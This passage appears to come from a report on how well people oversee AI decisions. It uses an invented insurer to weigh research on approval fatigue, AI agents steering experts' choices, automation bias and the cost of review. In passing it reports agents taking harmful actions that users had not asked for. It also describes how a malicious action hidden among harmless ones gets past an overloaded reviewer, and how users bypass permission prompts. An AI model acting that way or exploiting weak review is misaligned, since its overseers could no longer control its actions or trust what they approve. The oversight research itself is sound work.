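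The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like approval fatigue, though people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start. Randomizing the command's position would rule this out, but Anthropic does not report whether it did so. About five in six testers approved the command even when it came early, so fatigue can explain only part of the failure, and shorter queues alone would not have made them good reviewers.

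The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers had no code or customers to protect, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. An engineer at the insurer has more to lose, but she may have approved thousands of harmless commands over several months, and the mistakes she needs to catch are often less obvious than a clearly dangerous command.

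Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made the classifier the default for many of its customers, and it promotes the change partly by saying that agents get more done when they can run without interruption. The company designed the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. A clearly dangerous command is likely to be one of these, so the trial compared people with the classifier on the kind of action it was designed to block. The trial did not test whether people or the classifier would notice harmless code that does the wrong job.

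A detection rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything stops every error. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this trial. It reports that the classifier refuses something in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, but doesn't say how many of those refusals were justified.

Weaker evidence from real work agrees with the trial. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% of the sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% where the classifier decided. A language model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so some may have kept manual approval because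 they were working on riskier systems.

For the insurer, the trial is most relevant to decisions that arrive in large numbers and take seconds to approve. If the AI overpaid 100 refunds a day and clerks checked every refund but caught errors at the same rate as the testers did late in a session, they would stop about five of the overpayments. The real number may be lower, because an overpayment of 40 euros is probably harder to notice than a destructive command.

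### Approval rates in everyday use

Claude Code users who have not switched off permission prompts approve 97% of them. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. The trial is better evidence for this than the approval rate, because most commands are routine and deserve approval. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user who refused 3% of prompts would reject at least 29 safe commands in every 1,000 and might still approve the dangerous one.

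Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for a whole task, 13 times the rate for single commands. These rates don't measure how many errors users catch, because a user can reject a sound plan if she prefers a different method or realises from reading it that she asked for the wrong thing. Anthropic says that the overall strategy tends to be where users most want to exercise judgment. Users who ask for a plan may also be more inclined to review. To measure the detection rate for plans, researchers would have to mix faulty plans with sound ones and count how many of each users reject.

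The 39% suggests that people engage with a plan enough to form an opinion about it. An engineer who reads "move all customer records to the new database tonight" can object without knowing any of the commands involved. If she sees the same work as 60 separate commands, she has to reconstruct the plan before she can object. The content of requests may therefore matter as much as their number, though the usage data cannot separate the two effects.

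### Judgement calls without a wrong answer

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that article, with 50 analysts experienced in inferring cause and effect from data. The analysts used Claude Code to find out whether an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended what the cooperative should do with the programme.

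The analysts made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes some of these choices, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating costs, and whether to assess all the member farms or a narrower group. For each choice, without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

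The analysts agreed with the agents 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had had no influence. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen if the agent favoured it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent then argued for the other one. When the agent agreed with them, they switched in only 6%.

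The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Of the analysts whose agents favoured expanding the programme, 54% recommended expansion, compared with 36% of the others. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that if the agents had no influence, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would occur about 7 times in 100. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* adds that the p-value is 0.037 without adjustments for the participants' characteristics, and that both tests are one-sided, which makes a low value easier to reach. With only 50 analysts, the experiment cannot distinguish a moderate effect from none.

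The agents may nevertheless have influenced the recommendations indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict whether an analyst would recommend rolling out the programme or ending it, using only the methods the agent had favoured. Their predictions were right in 82% of cases, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The choice of method affects the estimated benefit, and the analysts based their recommendations largely on that estimate. Someone who checks only the last step of such an analysis can reason carefully from an estimate that was partly determined by chance.

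None of these percentages measures how often analysts catch errors, because every option was defensible. As TecnoAndroid argues, a person who follows a sound and convincing argument has not necessarily given up her independence. A single analyst may do no harm by accepting the agent's suggestion, but it matters more when one AI makes the same suggestion to everybody. If the AI always takes "unable to work" to mean unable to do any job, and the handlers nearly always accept this, the insurer has adopted a strict policy towards all its disabled customers without anyone deciding to.

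The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers deliberately made the agents' preferences stronger. An ordinary agent may therefore sway people less. There are also signs that working with the agent helped. The 50 analysts who used one took a median of 65 minutes, and three made serious errors of method. The 11 who chose to work without an agent took a median of 90 minutes, and six made serious errors. But those 11 were less experienced on average, so Mediafax warns that the agent may not explain the difference.

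The analysts' accounts complicate the idea of testing comprehension. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and slightly more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Such an approver could state her decision and give a good reason for it, but the reason would be the agent's. To find out whether she had weighed the alternatives, a questioner would need to ask about something the agent had not argued.

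### Choosing among people and projects

In the European Commission's experiment on recruitment and lending, reviewers followed an unfair AI as readily as a fair one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that the professionals took the AI's advice in 55% of cases. In its own account of the experiment, the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025).

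The 55% rate is far below the 86% in the analysts' experiment. EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier described the same professionals as having "largely ignored" the AI. That is compatible with the 55% rate because, if the choice was between two applicants, someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it about half the time. The advice did have some effect, since the fair AI reduced gender bias, but the professionals were no more suspicious of the biased system than of the fair one.

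The reviewers may not have been able to detect the discrimination. An AI that discriminates can make a plausible recommendation in each case, and the pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares many cases. If the insurer's AI refused claims from people with foreign names more often, a handler who read one file after another could miss it. Reading each file more carefully would not help, because the handler would still be reviewing cases one at a time.

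People can also follow a biased AI much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment at the University of Washington in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview. They first chose without help and then with suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices came to mirror the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the participants had little other basis for choosing among them, much like the analysts who had to choose between two defensible methods. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was.

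Giving reviewers the AI's reasons can make them less likely to disagree with it. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject a proposal, and the rest saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators followed the AI more often when they saw a rationale, especially when the recommendation was to reject.

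Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons made no better decisions than those who saw only its recommendation, judging by in-depth evaluations from experts. However, both groups made better decisions than the group without the AI's advice. Relying on an AI can improve the average decision and still make people less likely to catch its mistakes, which is the main reason the insurer wants handlers. The evaluators were also screening quickly, so the result may not hold for someone who has time to compare the AI's reasons with the file.

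### Wrong advice and confidence

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". Their participants could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher with a correct assistant than with none, and about 15 points lower with an incorrect one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, summarise the work as showing that people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident.

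Marcoccia and colleagues studied another response to doubt, declining to answer. An approver can do this by sending a file back instead of approving or refusing it. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six hard questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They could always say they did not know. The researchers chose questions that their AI answered wrongly almost every time, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

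In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repetition with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments, when nothing depended on accuracy, people without the AI answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 9.2% for people with access to it. Some participants must have abandoned answers they knew or could have worked out. The researchers measured confidence in one experiment, where it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

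Participants answering the film questions had no file where they could look up the turtle, whereas the handler can open the surgeon's letters. The experiments therefore show how readily people accept an answer they cannot judge, but not how well they search for evidence against it. The AI in the experiments was also wrong almost every time. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right, as the insurer's presumably is.

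### Whether people look harder when more is at stake

If approvers naturally take more care over serious decisions, an organisation might not need to prescribe more understanding for them. Marcoccia and colleagues tested a small-scale version of this idea. In experiments 2, 3 and 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing if they declined. The researchers explained the payment once in experiment 2 and repeated it with every question in experiments 3 and 4. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it.

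| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Payment did little to restore people's willingness to say "I don't know". Even with money at stake, people with the AI declined to answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 21 to 41% for people without the AI. But payment raised the share of correct answers among people with the AI by five to seven percentage points, which doubled the share in experiment 4. Paid participants also consulted the AI less often when they could choose, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3.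 Payment closed about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without the AI in experiments 3 and 4, but very little of it in experiment 2.

The remaining reliance on the AI was expensive under the rules of experiment 2. A paid participant with average results would have lost about 38 cents over six questions with AI, and about 8 cents without it. Declining every question would have avoided any loss. The sums were tiny, however, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes, or a threat to someone's reputation, might have had more effect.

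Older research is more encouraging about accountability. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which found that people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and were less likely to accept a recommendation despite evidence against it. Psychologists have also found that people withhold more answers when errors have worse consequences, and that they usually give other people's advice too little weight. Shaw and Nave, by contrast, found that incentives did not eliminate cognitive surrender. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can take more care when more is at stake and still miss most errors.

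In all the experiments with payment, people knew what was at stake before they answered, but reviewers often don't. The dangerous command in Anthropic's trial was by far the most serious request the testers saw, yet it appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones.

Showing the approver the insurer's stakes level before she opens the file could provide the missing warning, but it would not be enough by itself. Judging by the film experiments, she might consult the AI less and overrule it more often, but still accept its answers too readily.

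Anthropic advises users of its classifier to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if people review a rare change they know to be serious much more carefully than the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon. That is plausible, and the reactions to plans are consistent with it, but the trial did not measure how well people review such changes.

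### Longer reviews by experts

The insurer's disability handlers have more time than the testers and know more about their cases than people answering film questions. There is less research on this kind of review, and much of it does not provide a detection rate.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes security analysts who investigate alerts about possible attacks on a computer network. An AI companion drafts a report on each alert, with a verdict and, where it suspects an attack, a recommended action. The paper reports that analysts who deleted the recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of the draft, while those who accepted it kept 97.2%. The amount of text an expert changes is therefore a poor measure of whether she agrees, because she can reject the AI's main conclusion by deleting one sentence.

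The analysts also settled most of the 40 alerts that the AI had called uncertain, closing 26 as harmless and leaving only 12 uncertain. They showed the kind of independent judgement that was lacking in the film experiments, though they tended towards greater certainty than the AI. It is unclear whether they judged well, because the verdicts were partly matters of opinion and there was no definitive answer to compare them with.

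When the AI classified an alert as harmless, its draft contained no recommendations, so analysts had none to delete. If the AI overlooks an attack, the analyst therefore has to notice that something is missing from the draft. The insurer has the same difficulty when its AI recommends doing nothing. A handler may question a proposed refusal more readily than the AI's failure to ask for a second medical report.

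Doctors are trained to judge when an AI is wrong, but they don't always disagree with it in the right cases. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) describes radiologists who read scans with an AI tool called CheXpert. They frequently overrode its predictions when it was confident, and frequently replaced their own better predictions with its predictions when it was uncertain. The tool gave them little indication of when to trust it. Some of their disagreement may have been justified, because radiologists also use medical histories and conversations that the tool could not process. A department that looked only at how often they overrode the tool might have credited them with independent judgment and missed the cases where they were wrong to defer to it.

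Scientific peer review provides a more favourable example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents wrote papers on two well-defined research problems, aiming for the standard of a leading conference. The agents' own review process mostly returned a "Weak Reject", but human experts rejected the papers unambiguously. The experts found serious problems with the data, which came from artificial datasets too small to support firm conclusions or from a narrow set of hand-picked examples. Recognising these problems requires knowing what evidence a good study would have included, so checking each statement in the paper is not enough.

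So experts who examine a whole piece of work can find the kind of flaw that an AI's own checks underrate. But this evidence comes from two papers, both poor, and reviewers who rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. An experiment on disability claims would need to include sound refusals as well as wrong ones. It would also need to record how well the handlers understood each file, because none of the studies above shows whether reviewers who understand a case better catch more errors in it.

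Until somebody runs such an experiment, the insurer has no published detection rate to use for decision C. It should not assume that its handlers stop only 13.6% of wrong refusals, since that figure comes from people clicking through commands in somebody else's software. It also can't assume that half an hour with the file raises the rate to 80 or 90%, because the analysts worked with their agents for about an hour and a coin flip still decided most of their choices of method.

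## How much review is worth its cost

Nobody has measured how many wrong disability refusals the insurer's handlers stop, but the insurer can calculate how many they would have to stop for their reviews to be worth the money. It can use the same calculation to decide which decisions not to review individually and how many reviewers it needs for the rest.

### The basic test

Suppose that the AI gets one kind of decision wrong with probability p, and that a wrong decision costs L euros on average. Without review, the expected loss per decision is p × L. A reviewer with detection rate d stops that share of the wrong decisions, so she prevents a loss of p × L × d per decision. Her time costs c, and the delay while the decision waits for her costs w. Review pays if

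p × L × d > c + w

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every kind of error. Suppose the insurer's AI is 98% sure of a recommendation and its confidence is accurate. For a refund with €60 at risk, the expected loss is €1.20, which is less than the cost of two minutes of a clerk's time. For a disability refusal with €30,000 at risk, the expected loss is €600. Letting the AI act alone at 98% confidence would therefore be sensible for refunds but far too risky for disability refusals.

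L has to include harm to customers, because a wrong disability refusal saves the insurer money.

### The insurer's figures

The insurer's reviewers cost €60 an hour, or one euro a minute. The error rates and losses below are invented. The two detection rates are only illustrative, since they come from Anthropic's trial with dangerous commands, which did not involve insurance.

| | A: refund | B: software change | C: disability refusal |
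|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Average loss per error | €60 | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | €0.60 | €400 | €1,500 |
| Cost of review | €2 (2 minutes) | €30 (30 minutes) | €45 (45 minutes) |
| Loss prevented at 13.6% detection | €0.08 | €54 | €204 |
| Loss prevented at 5% detection | €0.03 | €20 | €75 |
| Detection rate needed to break even | Impossible | 7.5% | 3% |

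Even a clerk who caught every wrong refund would prevent only 60 cents of losses for every €2 of her time. Reviewing a software change is worth its cost at a detection rate of 13.6% but not at 5%, so the insurer needs to know its engineers' detection rate. Reviewing a disability refusal is worth its cost at either rate. The €30,000 is about 21 months of the bus driver's benefit.

B's average loss is much smaller than the worst case that determined its stakes level, because the engineers undo most faulty changes within minutes. The average is the right figure for this test, as long as it includes the rare errors that cause large losses.

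The table leaves out the cost of delay. At 13.6% detection, the engineer's review of a software change prevents €24 more in losses than it costs. If the change would save the insurer €100 a day and waits half a day for her, the delay costs €50 and the review is no longer worth its cost. Some decisions, such as blocking a payment that looks fraudulent, cannot wait at all. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that when a competent reviewer would need more time than is available, the organisation should set limits for the action in advance instead of putting it in an approval queue.

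Reviewers also stop correct decisions. If a handler overturned one in 100 correct refusals and the insurer paid €30,000 each time, these payments would average €285 per reviewed refusal. That is more than the €204 in losses she prevents per reviewed refusal by catching 13.6% of the wrong ones. The insurer can avoid most of this cost by having her send doubtful files for a second medical opinion instead of paying at once.

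If an automated check comes before the reviewer, the insurer should count only the errors that the check misses. The testers in Anthropic's trial refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. If the insurer had an equally good automated check for software errors, the expected loss per change would fall from €400 to €44. An engineer who caught 6 in 116 of the remaining errors would then prevent a loss of about €2.30 per change, while her review costs €30. She might do much better if she looked for errors that the automated check wasn't built to find.

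### The Learned Hand formula

American courts use a similar comparison to decide whether someone was negligent. It comes from a case about the Anna C, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944. Two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines, but it broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody was on board to notice the leak.

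In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand held that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L.

Hand's formula has no separate term for the detection rate, but the court did consider what the bargee could have changed. The two men would have ignored any protest he made about the lines, so the owner recovered all of the collision damages. But the bargee could have found the leak and called the nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. An approver whom nobody would listen to prevents no loss, just as the bargee's protest about the lines would have prevented none.

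The duty also varied with the circumstances. Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbour, but wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and left open whether he had to be there at night. The insurer could likewise review every software change in the month after it replaces its AI model, when errors are more likely, and review fewer changes after that.

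Nanda Min Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies the formula to people who oversee AI and finds B, the burden, hard to value. If a hospital buys an AI because it detects tumours that doctors cannot see, a doctor cannot verify its findings, however much effort they make. A court could then excuse the hospital because the burden was too high, or blame it with hindsight because a patient was harmed. Htin would make the burden concrete by requiring specific measures, such as training reviewers on the system's failures. He also points out that liability insurers already apply the formula in effect, because a company will adopt a safety measure if it costs less than the premium it saves.

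The insurer can use Hand's formula to explain to an American court why it does not review every refund. The explanation might not protect it in other countries, and a court might not accept the insurer's figures.

### How long each review should last

So far the choice has been between a 45-minute review and none, but the insurer must also decide whether a forty-sixth minute is worth another euro. *Counting the Bandages* (Solomon Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance that an existing error is still undetected falls exponentially with time. A reviewer should stop when another minute would cost more than the loss it is likely to prevent.

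Suppose a handler needs 15 minutes on average to find an error in a disability file that contains one. After 45 minutes she would have found 95% of such errors, but another minute of review would still prevent about €5 of expected loss. She should review the file for about 69 minutes in total, when the benefit of another minute falls to one euro, which is what that minute costs.

These figures are optimistic because Lijo assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find the error. A handler who assumes that "unable to work" means unable to do any job could read the bus driver's file all day without questioning the refusal. How well she understands the case affects whether she can find an error and how long it takes her.

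Lijo also predicts that making drafts easier to check improves quality more than making the AI more accurate. In his model, a reviewer who knows that the AI has improved spends less time checking, so about as many errors get through as before. Fewer get through only when the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worth the time. If the reviewer can find errors faster, however, fewer get through. For the insurer, a link from the medical finding to the surgeon's letters could therefore improve quality more than a slightly more accurate model, although Lijo has not tested this prediction on people.

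### How many reviewers the insurer needs

Reviewing 40 software changes a day for 30 minutes each takes 20 hours. Reviewing 30 disability refusals a day for 45 minutes each takes 22.5 hours. If a person can review carefully for five hours a day, this work requires four engineers and five claims handlers.

Spending two minutes on each of the 2,000 refunds would take about 67 more hours and require another 13 people. They would cost €4,000 a day and could prevent at most €1,200 of loss.

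Nine people can provide 45 hours of careful review, 2.5 hours more than the insurer needs. It falls behind if one of them is ill or if four more refusals than usual arrive. It needs a tenth reviewer or a rule about which reviews can wait.

A growing workload is harder to deal with. Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow* that careful review is possible only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewers' total time. If this workload grew by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers would postpone the overload by only 2.6 years. At that rate, the insurer's 2.5 spare hours would last less than three months. Naito has not calibrated his model against real institutions, but the calculation applies to any steady growth that outpaces hiring.

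Naito recommends limiting the flow of work instead. He writes mainly about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anybody can submit as much as they like. The insurer can limit software changes more easily, because it decides how many its own agents may propose in a day. It can't limit how many of its customers become unable to work, so it needs spare handlers for decision C. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the work exceeds it, they say, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

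### When reviewing more stops fewer errors

Suppose the insurer orders its nine reviewers to check every refund as well, without hiring anyone. They now have 109 hours of work and 45 hours to do it in. If they shorten every review in proportion, a software change gets 12 minutes, a disability refusal 19 minutes and a refund 49 seconds. If the detection rate then falls from 13.6% to 5%, the daily results change as follows:

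| | Loss prevented when reviewing B and C | Loss prevented when reviewing A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| A: refunds | €0 | €60 |
| B: software changes | €2,176 | €800 |
| C: disability refusals | €6,120 | €2,250 |
| Total | €8,296 | €3,110 |

The reviewers check 30 times as many decisions but prevent less than half as much loss. The fall in the detection rate to 5% is an assumption, but the insurer would lose money by checking the refunds even after a far smaller fall, to just below 13.3%. At the original rate, checking them would add only €163.

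There is some evidence that shorter reviews are worse. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. After a promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how overload affects a reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions. A language model scored 125 actions for risk, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When that number was 25, the best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending the reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through.

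Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the fatigue assumed in the simulation and is not a finding about people. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The size of the effect is therefore unreliable, but some effect of this kind is likely wherever attention declines with the number of requests.

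An attacker could get a malicious action approved by hiding it among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got past the reviewer 40% of the time when the system sent 88% of harmless actions for review. When the system sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A repair firm that wanted the insurer to pay a false invoice might submit it on the same day as dozens of small genuine ones.

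Overloaded people may also turn off the review. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

An organisation can make the overload worse by setting a reliability target without checking whether its reviewers can meet it. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many cases an AI agent would have to pass to people to reach a given reliability. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases needing review rose by 23 percentage points. A manager who responds to poor reviews by ordering more would tire the reviewers further, and might then think she needs even more.

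### Sampling refunds

Checking every refund costs more than it saves, but the insurer still needs to find out if the AI starts to misread a clause. It can check a random sample every week. If 3% of refunds are wrong, the chance that a sample of n refunds contains no errors is 0.97^n. This falls below 5% at 99 refunds, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one error.

Sampling an error helps only if the reviewer notices it. If reviewers notice half of the errors, the insurer must review 199 refunds for the same 95% chance of finding an error. If they notice 13.6%, it must review 733.

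Checking a sample of 199 refunds a week at two minutes each takes less than seven hours and costs about €400. If 3% of all refunds were wrong by €60 each, the insurer would lose €18,000 a week. Checking the sample therefore costs little compared with the loss it can reveal, though checking every refund would be a waste.

A reviewer can find one error even when nothing new has gone wrong. If the usual error rate is 1%, a sample of 99 will include at least one error 63% of the time. The reviewer has to find out why the refund was wrong. If two errors come from the same clause, she should look at every recent refund that relied on that clause.

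If reviewers notice every error and find none in a sample of 99 refunds, the manager can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all refunds are wrong. Even with perfect reviewers, a two-minute check of every refund would be worth its cost only if at least 3.3% were wrong, so she has good reason to keep sampling. Lijo gives the general rule that showing an error rate is below q takes about 3/q cases with no errors. To show that its AI is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, an organisation would need to check about 3,000 cases and find every one correct.

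Somebody other than the AI must pick the sample at random. The insurer may need to check a larger share if one error leads to others, for example if the AI treats past refunds as precedents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this kind of spread. In its example, when an agent's expected harm per action is about a third of the cost of a review, as it is for refunds, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of all actions. The rate at which errors spread in that example is illustrative, so the insurer should not copy the one-fifth figure.

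### A company whose output outran its reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a mid-sized software company that increased its output faster than its capacity for review. The study covers January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the program.

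The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

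The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully, but if they had read all the extra code as carefully as before, they would probably have commented on more of it.

Review also became slower for the changes that people examined properly. Before the increase, one in ten changes with a commented review took longer than about 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes skipped this kind of review.

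He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers did not do a disproportionate amount of repair work after submitting AI-written code. The lost reviews may never have caught many errors, in which case the company saved time with little loss of quality. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people no longer looked for. But a company usually undoes a change only after someone notices that it is faulty, and these figures do not measure security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers also did not assign review at random, so they cannot tell what more human review would have achieved.

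The company was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, but public code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, and reviewers wrote fewer comments per line on all kinds of code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review when the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. The main problem there was the total volume of code.

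Some developers want to remove human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (He et al., 2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By the cost test, this is reasonable only if, after automated checks, a reviewer's time would cost more than the losses she could be expected to prevent. The paper recommends deciding in advance which changes need no human review, and setting targets for the depth of review alongside targets for output. It leaves open how much a person must understand before code goes into use.

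### Where the calculation breaks down

Averages are a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Suppose one software change in 20,000 causes a loss of €10 million. This adds €500 to the expected loss from each change, more than all the ordinary errors together. The insurer makes about 10,000 changes a year, so there is only a 39% chance that a year's records include such a loss. If they don't, an estimate based on them will be far too low. Even a correct average is not enough if a single loss could ruin the company. It can be worth spending more than the expected loss to avoid that risk, just as the insurer's customers pay more in premiums than they expect to get back in claims.

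Decision D, the market entry, has no series of similar decisions from which the board could estimate an error rate. If analysts and directors spent 200 hours reviewing it at €60 an hour, the review would cost €12,000. It would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of losing €40 million by 0.03 percentage points. Almost any amount of review passes that test, so the board must decide how much is enough by asking what the directors still do not understand and how long the opportunity will last.

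The estimated error rate may also be wrong for ordinary decisions. Htin wants companies to report AI failures and near misses to a central database, because without such data nobody can estimate the probability in Hand's formula. The insurer has this problem with disability refusals, since many claimants who are wrongly refused never appeal. If it relied on successful appeals and estimated an error rate of 0.5% instead of the true 5%, it would expect a review that detects 13.6% of errors and costs €45 to prevent only about €20 of loss. It would then stop a review that actually prevents €204. To estimate the rate properly, doctors and claims specialists would have to re-examine a random sample of all refusals, including uncontested ones.

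Lijo calculates that trusting an AI too much is worse than trusting it too little. In his example, a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error. If she thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does, she saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once missed errors are counted. If she thinks it errs ten times more often, she loses only seven minutes. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI checked another AI's reports against company filings. When he told the checker that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each report, and 22.5% of the reports went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. People may behave differently from the AI checker, but the calculation is a reason to start with too much review of a new system and reduce it as audit results come in.

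The test also leaves out how losses are distributed. If L is the amount of the benefit, then under the test a claimant insured for €3,000 a month deserves ten times as much review as one insured for €300, even if the smaller benefit is all that keeps the second claimant in her home. The insurer can avoid this by giving every disability refusal the same minimum review.

Some people have a right to a human decision whatever it costs. If the AI improved until only one disability refusal in 1,000 was wrong, a 45-minute review that catches 13.6% of errors would prevent an average loss of about €4. The review costs €45, so the insurer should abandon it by the cost test. But the GDPR would still restrict solely automated decisions based on the bus driver's medical records, and the driver may reasonably object to a company deciding that hearing his side is not worth €45. The insurer should therefore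 first provide the review that the law and its own minimum require, and use the cost test only to decide whether to add more.

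## Presenting a decision and checking that it was understood

The insurer has set aside 45 minutes for a handler to review each disability refusal. What she learns in that time depends on what the screen shows her and how far along the AI's work is when she sees it. Afterwards, somebody has to check whether she understood the decision.

### Plan, action or result

An organisation can ask a person to approve an AI agent's plan before work starts, a single action just before the agent takes it, or the finished result.

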